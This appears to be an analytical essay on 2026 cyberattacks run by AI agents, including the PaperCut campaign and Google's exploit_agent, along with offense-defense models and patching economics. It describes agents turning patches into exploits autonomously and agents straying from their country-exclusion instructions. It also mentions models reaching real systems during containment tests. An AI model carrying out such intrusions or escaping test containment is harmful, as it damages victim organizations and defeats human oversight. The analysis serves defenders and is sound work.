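PaperCut's software manages printing for organizations, including many schools. On August 27, 2026, the company issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, SC Media reports. Four days later, another operator, probably Russian-speaking, began building exploits for the same flaws. GreyNoise, whose sensors record attacks across the internet, reconstructed the timing.

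| Time since the operator began | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator downloads the advisory and both versions of the software, patched and unpatched |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | The agents compare the two versions and develop exploits |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | The system asks the operator for permission to continue |
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in at a real organization, in Australia |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Full control of that organization's Windows network |
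| 17 hours 45 minutes | Mass attack begins, with 11 organizations breached in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 32 hours 30 minutes | More than 223 servers breached |
| 49 hours | Last recorded break-in |

The operator ran hundreds of agents using Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents broke into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the servers, probably because so many schools use PaperCut. The agents collected passwords or other credentials from 280 servers, but gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations. That number might have been higher if the operator had followed up on every break-in promptly. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the operator planned to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access.

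Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* adds evidence about how the operator and the agents divided the work. While investigating an attack on a PaperCut server, the security company traced the activity to the operator's own server, which had a file directory open to the internet. The files included notes that an AI assistant appears to have written so that a later session could continue the job. The notes mention things "requested by user" and a scan "interrupted by user". A person therefore set the goals and sometimes intervened, while the agents researched, wrote and debugged the tools and kept track of the targets. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the techniques were familiar and that AI mainly reduced the human effort needed to use them on hundreds of systems.

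The agents also learned from failure, as in the laboratory searches for evasive malware. On September 1, the operator's software started on 517 targets, and a summary from that day sorts 291 failures by cause. If both figures describe the same run, the attacks on 226 targets, or 44%, succeeded. That fits GreyNoise's count of more than 223 breached servers by the end of the day. The software could retry failed targets for up to 100 rounds.

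The operator had told the system to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's list of victims contains 20 servers in eight of them. GreyNoise attributes this to agents departing from their instructions. Another explanation is that the system located each server using a free database, and such databases make mistakes. The operator's notes contain a later instruction to exclude four of the eight countries, perhaps because someone had noticed the problem.

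### exploit_agent and the absence of a person

On September 8, Google published another report on attackers' use of AI. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes the report's main case, a profit-seeking group whose team of AI agents collected thousands of passwords and keys. But Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline, in which software does everything from finding a flaw to attacking a victim.

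Google changed that assessment on November 16. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on a server that the attackers had left open to the internet. The software continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without human involvement. It could use several commercial language models and others that ran on the attackers' own machines.

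People still had to build the system and supply the access keys for the models. The system included a comment in Russian explaining where to put the keys. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, attributes the system to Russian speakers, although such a comment is limited evidence of who operated it.

The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The server also contained tools for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have been stolen with those rather than with AI-written exploits. The public evidence that someone built and ran such a system is therefore stronger than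 the evidence of how well it worked.

Google expects attackers to prefer flaws that already have patches, because a patch limits what a model has to search, while a zero-day could be anywhere in a program. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Newsweek that attackers are mostly still exploiting known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

Other operators have automated parts of an intrusion. Riley reports that one attacker used an agent framework in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and that another used a customized framework to scan organizations across Asia between late August and early October. Unit 42 describes an operator who sent instructions by Telegram to an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent chose targets, collected exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention. It may have needed less supervision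 than the PaperCut agents, but it collected existing tools, while exploit_agent wrote its own exploits.

### How fast exploits follow patches

Google does not appear to have published how long exploit_agent took to turn a patch into a working exploit. To illustrate the speed, Riley's account of the report cites PaperCut, where security researchers and the company Huntress used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. GreyNoise's four-hour figure runs from the start of the operator's work, four days after the advisory, to the first break-in. The attackers who had been exploiting the flaws before August 27 had working exploits before the patch was released.

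Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and 5 days for 2023. Most of this fall came before AI agents could write useful exploits, so AI cannot explain it. These averages include only flaws that attackers exploited, which makes the typical flaw look more urgent than it is. They can also overstate the time to exploitation, because investigators may not notice the first attack.

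Verizon's 2024 breach report found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalog of flaws known to be exploited. Organizations in general are probably slower, because the data come from systems that somebody was already scanning for flaws.

Faster exploits do the most harm to organizations that patch quickly. The table assumes that organizations fix their systems at a steady rate.

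| Time to fix half of the systems | Still open after 1 day | Still open after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 99% | 94% |
| 14 days | 95% | 78% |
| 2 days | 71% | 18% |

If attackers need one day instead of five, the share of systems still unpatched when the attacks begin rises by only 5 percentage points in the group that patches slowest, and by 53 points in the group that patches fastest. Organizations that take months to patch were already exposed when exploits took weeks to write. The larger change for them is that one operator can now attack hundreds of organizations in a day, so an attacker is more likely to reach them before they patch.

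Patching is less regular in practice than in the table. Some organizations patch within hours and others never do, and an emergency warning like PaperCut's can speed up patching considerably.

### What noisy agents give away

Google found that agents working without restrictions leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. Otto describes this as attackers trading stealth for speed. In the repeated-attempts model, a higher risk of exposure from each failed attempt sharply lowers the attacker's chance of ever succeeding.

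This helps the defender only if exposure sets the attacker back. GreyNoise had been tracking malicious activity from one of the PaperCut operator's internet addresses since early July 2026, almost two months before the campaign, but the operator still launched attacks from it. An attacker with hundreds of targets can also tolerate setting off alarms at many of them. An alarm at one school protects others only if that school or its security company quickly shares what it learned and the others act on it.

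People may also respond too late. When the PaperCut agents gained full control of a network, they did so in 5 to 144 minutes. In the fastest cases, an analyst who reads an alert an hour later can only clean up the damage. Automatic blocking can act in time, and in at least one case Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches a server, stopped the attack. GreyNoise takes this as evidence that ordinary hardening still works, but it doesn't report how many targets had such protection.

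Attackers can make agents harder to detect by slowing them down or limiting what they may do. The agents would then lose some of the speed that makes them attractive, so defenders could benefit even if the agents no longer gave themselves away.

The known cases may also make AI-run attacks look noisier and clumsier than they are, because more careful attackers would be much less likely to appear in these reports. The operators of both exploit_agent and the PaperCut campaign left their own servers open to the internet. The users of the May zero-day left a model's invented severity score in their script, and the GTG-1002 operators worked through a company that could monitor them.

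### The cost of patching in a hurry

Organizations can reduce their exposure by patching faster, but a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) describes outages between November 11 and 17, 2026, that affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. During the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

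The clearest link to AI is indirect. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. This is one official's explanation of one outage, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI.

Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is. As an invented example, suppose that an untested patch breaks an essential system 2% of the time, that three days of testing would cut this to 0.5%, and that a break-in costs ten times as much as an outage. Testing is then worth the delay only if the chance of a break-in is below 0.05% a day, or one in 2,000.

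During the PaperCut campaign, a server on the operator's broadest target list probably had around a one in ten chance of being broken into. Blackpoint Cyber found that the list held 4,107 addresses, and the AI agents broke into at least 440 servers within three days. The estimate is rough because the attackers also used other lists and some of the listed servers may already have been patched. The risk is usually much lower for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, so testing the patch before installing it is sensible. AI agents make that judgment harder because a flaw can go from unexploited to exploited within hours.

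An organization can sometimes avoid choosing between the risk of a break-in and the risk of an outage by cutting off access to the vulnerable system while it tests the patch. This works for most print servers, which don't need to be reachable from the whole internet, but not for an airline's booking system, which customers have to reach online.

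## How far the malware record predicts the offense-defense balance

The record on malware evasion helps forecast AI-run attacks only if similar factors decide the outcome of both. Before AI agents could take part, researchers modeled how attackers and defenders compete over software flaws, and their models help identify those factors.

### Three models of attack and defense

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) challenges the common assumption that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. It compares the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defense to the defender, minus its cost. This comparison makes sense only for a specific operation between specific opponents.

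Slayton's example is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Most of the money went to intelligence, because the engineers who run such machinery pass much of their knowledge to each other without storing it on a computer. An AI agent that wrote exploits cheaply would have cut only part of the cost. But both sides valued the nuclear program at far more than the cost of the operation, so a high cost doesn't rule out an attack.

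Slayton also attributes much of the attackers' apparent advantage to badly managed defenses, which organizations can fix by scanning for flaws and installing updates. All of this is hard to quantify. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. In their model, a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds D and fixes them, and the attacker is left on average with

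S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero-days. The table applies the formula to a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days left if the attacker finds as many | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

If an attacker and a defender each find two flaws, doubling that to four helps the attacker, because they seldom find the same flaw and most of the attacker's finds stay open. Doubling it again to eight helps the defender, who by then has fixed nearly everything the attacker could find.

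The defender does even better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. If their tools found the same flaws in the same order, an attacker making the same effort as the defender would find nothing the defender had missed. Attackers and defenders now often use the same few AI models, so the flaws they find may overlap more than those found by human experts did.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect no such turning point in missile defense, because defenders probably can't fill the sky with interceptors. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 90% of the time, on average one of 10 missiles gets through, and 10 of 100. Malware evasion resembles this case, since attackers can produce new versions of a program without end. The match isn't perfect, because a detector can scan more files with almost no extra effort. But if programs contain a limited number of flaws, the malware record is too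 pessimistic a guide to exploits in the long run.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, give a reason to doubt that defenders will soon reach that limit. They describe the number of new flaws found per week, after t weeks of searching, as

R = C × t^(−α)

where C is the rate after one week and α measures how quickly the search dries up. For simple fuzzing, α was between 2 and 4. For people who report flaws to companies for a reward, it was about 0.4. With α at 2, the weekly rate after a year is less than a two-thousandth of its starting value. At 0.4 it is still 21%, and for an imagined AI with α at 0.04 it is 85%.

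A fast but unimaginative tool therefore suits defenders, who can run it before they release a program and leave few flaws for anyone else to find. A more creative tool could keep finding flaws in released software for years, and attackers could use each flaw until organizations had patched it. Lohn and Jackson accept that no program has infinitely many flaws, but they saw no sign that human searchers were running out of flaws to find.

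AI agents look more like the creative kind. Happe and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, software that experts had searched for years. The count doesn't show how quickly new finds will run out, so the turning point could be near or far away.

Lohn and Jackson also modeled the race between exploits and patches, using data from before AI agents. For flaws that became public before a patch existed, the share of systems open to a working exploit peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a summary from CSET, the Georgetown University center where the two worked, reports that 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 if exploits and patches both appeared instantly. Writing patches faster helps little because organizations are slow to install them.

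In the model, the share of systems that still haven't installed an available patch after t days is e^(−t/144), or half on day 100. If organizations installed patches five times as fast, only 3% of systems would be unpatched on day 100, but 71% would still be unpatched on day ten. Faster patching would have helped a great deal when exploits took weeks to appear, but it helps much less against an attacker who can produce one in four hours.

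A newer model, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), adds that attackers attract other attackers, so their number can grow for as long as a flaw stays open. In a numerical example, improving both sides' AI by the same factor did not necessarily keep systems equally secure. Defenders may therefore become less secure even if their AI improves as fast as the attackers'.

### What people now expect

The case for a lasting attacker advantage rests mostly on obstacles that better AI won't remove by itself. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the view of Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one reason is that operators of critical systems find AI security tools hard to adopt because there is no standard way to check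 their quality, while attackers can use whatever works. Lohn lists other long-standing arguments for the attacker's side, including that an attacker needs only one success and chooses the time and target, while defenders have more bureaucracy and must keep their systems reliable.

Events have only partly supported this view. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after June 2026, but Martin reports that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, victims may not have noticed the attacks, or patches may have arrived in time. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain in the short term because attacking costs less than defending, but they think the same agents may eventually give more organizations access to good defense.

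Some people expect defenders to come out ahead. Galina Antova, who runs the security startup Kai, says attackers are ahead now but defenders could gain a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months if organizations invest in faster defenses (Alspach, 2026, *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*). Kai sells autonomous defense, so Antova has a commercial interest in that forecast. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a better argument for the same conclusion. If defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, attackers run short of flaws to exploit. Formal proofs, such as those Claude wrote for 123 libraries, could speed up this process by ruling out whole classes of flaw at once.

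This argument is weakest for software already in use. A hardened library protects only the programs that have adopted it, and some organizations never install updates. Defenders could gain the advantage in new software but remain at a disadvantage in old software for many years.

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build offensive agents. They argue that the scarcity of skilled hackers once protected ordinary organizations, because a tailored attack was worth the effort only against a valuable target. If one attempt in 200 succeeds and a success brings in $20,000, an attempt earns $100 on average. That loses money if the attempt takes $1,000 of a person's time, but makes money if an agent can do it for $10. Thousands of small organizations can therefore become worth attacking without any improvement in the success rate.

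Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents that imitate such attackers, since tools that only list flaws don't show which ones an attacker would use or how. They propose measuring the skill of each version of an offensive agent before deciding where it may run. The agents would work only on isolated, closely monitored practice networks, and developers would use the findings to build defensive agents that can be released safely.

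They consider the objection that attackers may find AI agents too unreliable to use, and reply that phishing kits were also unreliable at first but still made money. The attacks of 2026 have since proved them right. Containment is a more serious problem for the proposal. Besides the incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute, Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The findings are also dangerous, because anyone who steals the list could exploit the flaws that nobody has repaired.

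Slayton's work supports part of the proposal. Offense and defense need similar skills, so a country can keep its hackers in practice by having them attack its own systems. Slayton opposes stockpiling software flaws for later use because doing so leaves everyone who runs the software exposed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the offense-defense balance as depending partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards, and does not predict a winner. In February 2026, it recorded no real attack that a general-purpose AI system had carried out from start to finish, but Happe and colleagues have since described JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in July 2026, as the first that a language model performed entirely. Lohn examined nine arguments for each side and 48 further claims about cyber conflict, and concluded that AI will strengthen some, weaken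 others and leave the rest unchanged.

### Where exploit writing resembles malware evasion

Malware evasion and exploit development are most alike in that automatic feedback is easy to get. A malware author learns from each verdict whether a change worked, and an exploit writer learns from each crash. Feedback on exploits can be more detailed, since ExploitBench can credit an agent for 16 separate steps toward full control, while many detectors return only yes or no.

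Attackers can also easily make many attempts in both malware evasion and AI-automated intrusion if they can practice in private. They can do this with a browser or a print server but not with a particular company's network, so the two are less alike in the later steps of an intrusion.

Neither kind of attacker needs inside knowledge, but exploit writers can often practice on the same program that the victim runs. The PaperCut agents developed their exploits on their own copies of the software and then used them against hundreds of strangers. An evader who practices on a research model has to guess what the real product is like, which is probably why such attacks mostly failed against leading antivirus products. Software that attackers can't obtain is better protected, because agents' results in tests that give them the source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code they can't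 see, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Detectors and patches can also both fail once attackers study them. Skylight's researchers studied Cylance's detector once and could then disguise most malware. Similarly, exploit_agent, the tool described in Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026), studies patches to create exploits. But this harms people who haven't installed the patch, whereas studying the detector harmed customers who were using the current product.

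### Where the comparison breaks down

A correct patch removes a flaw for good, so a slightly different exploit can't reopen it, though some patches turn out to be incomplete. Retraining a detector, by contrast, only changes which files it flags. Even hardened Android detectors failed 91.3% of the time once the attacker had more harmless code to add.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release AI models openly, stresses that the difference helps defenders only after organizations have tested and installed the patch. They now have almost no time to do this. Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits in which the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. Most of this drop had happened by 2023, so defenders were already falling behind before agents shortened the time further.

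A software company also has the complete program before any customer or attacker does, so it can search it for flaws with the best available agent and fix what it finds. Antivirus makers can attack their own detectors before release, but they can't examine malware that nobody has written yet. The software company's advantage is smaller for software already in use, and for volunteer maintainers who have neither the money for agents nor the time to check the agents' reports. In July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse meant to verify and rank flaws found with AI and pass them on to government and critical-infrastructure defenders.

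Finally, an intruder has to get through many stages, and defenders can detect the intruder at any of them. If an intruder has an 80% chance of passing each of five stages unnoticed, the chance of passing all five is only 33%. Evading a static detector is one stage, so a 79% evasion rate in a laboratory is weak evidence of how often a whole attack would succeed.

Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into a network, shows how the risk of discovery limits repeated attempts. They assume each message has a 3% chance of fooling its recipient and about a 2.5% chance of setting off an alarm that exposes the whole campaign. The attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI makes each message ten times as convincing and harder for people to recognize, the best number falls to nine and the chance rises to 84%.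 If automatic filters then learn to catch a quarter of such messages, the chance falls back to 28%.

Because AI agents can take over a network within minutes, the extra stages give much more protection to organizations that block intruders automatically than to those that wait for a person to read an alarm.

### Old predictions, scored

The research literature supported each of the following predictions by about 2020, on evidence from laboratories or models.

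| Prediction | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will need only a detector's verdicts, not the model | Borne out | A 2026 attack evaded unfamiliar Android detectors with 7.4 queries per file on average |
| Defenses that withstand old attacks will fail against attackers who study them | Borne out | An attacker with full access evaded three supposedly robust Android detectors 64% to 100% of the time |
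| Attacks developed on a research model will work on commercial products | Failed | Such files got past eight leading products 2.3% of the time, less often than randomly altered files |
| Real attackers will search automatically for ways around detectors | Partly borne out | An espionage group's agents rebuilt malware until no product detected it, but most known attackers used simpler disguises |
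| Automated flaw-finding will favor attackers at first | Partly borne out | Criminals had a zero-day exploit that AI probably helped to write, but Google reported no victims |
| Automated flaw-finding will favor defenders later | Untested | Proofs cover 123 libraries and only some kinds of failure |

The third prediction failed, which is reassuring about antivirus products but not about exploits, because exploit writers can usually practice on the real target.

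The fourth prediction is the hardest to score, because finished malware seldom shows whether its author used an automated search. Whether the fifth holds depends on what counts as finding a flaw. The PaperCut campaign did far more damage than any known AI-written zero-day, but its operator started from published patches. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model covers only flaws that defenders haven't found.

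A list like this also makes the literature look more accurate than it was, because the predictions that came true are easier to remember. The literature predicted what attackers could do in a laboratory more accurately than what they would choose to do. That is a reason to trust the 2026 tests as evidence of what agents can do, and to be more careful with forecasts of how many attackers will use agents and against whom.

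### Defensive lessons, scored

The next table shows how well five lessons from malware detection have held up since AI agents began attacking software and networks.

| Lesson | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use several layers, not a single model | Partly borne out | The PaperCut agents breached 440 servers but fully controlled the networks of only 12 organizations |
| Limit free probing | Partly borne out | Attackers can still practice on any product they can install |
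| Update quickly | Borne out | A campaign reached its first victim within four hours of starting work on a published patch |
| Test against attackers who know the defense | Borne out | Adaptive attacks broke most of the published language-model defenses in a 2025 test |
| Rely on features that attackers cannot drop | Untested | Experiments cover malware files, not agents moving through a network |

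The PaperCut figures only weakly support layered defenses, because the operator may not have followed up on every break-in. The argument for layers is stronger when no update exists yet. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter article from the venture capital firm a16z, relay Amazon's account of two flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, that leaked before their fix was ready. Attackers were trying to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out. During those hours, even people who install updates immediately had to rely on other defenses.

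Limits on probing work best where the defender runs the service. A vendor that scores files on its own servers can count and block suspicious submissions, and an AI company can close attackers' accounts. Developers of open models have no such control over attackers who run the models on their own machines.

The last lesson plausibly applies to intrusions too. An agent can rewrite its tools and vary its timing, but it still has to connect to computers, use someone's permissions and copy out any data it steals. Defenders can watch for those actions on their own networks. But ordinary employees do the same things, so an alarm on every login or file transfer would cause the same false-alarm problem that limits malware detectors.

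Decoys avoid much of that problem. Amazon noticed the early PHP attacks on servers that it runs only to attract attackers. Employees and customers have no reason to connect to these servers, so nearly every attempt to exploit one is a real attack, even though real attacks are rare elsewhere. An agent that quickly tries hundreds of targets is also more likely to hit a decoy than a careful person who tries three. Attackers could train agents to recognize decoys, and defenders would then have to make them more convincing. This would start a contest like the one between malware authors and detector makers since 2013.
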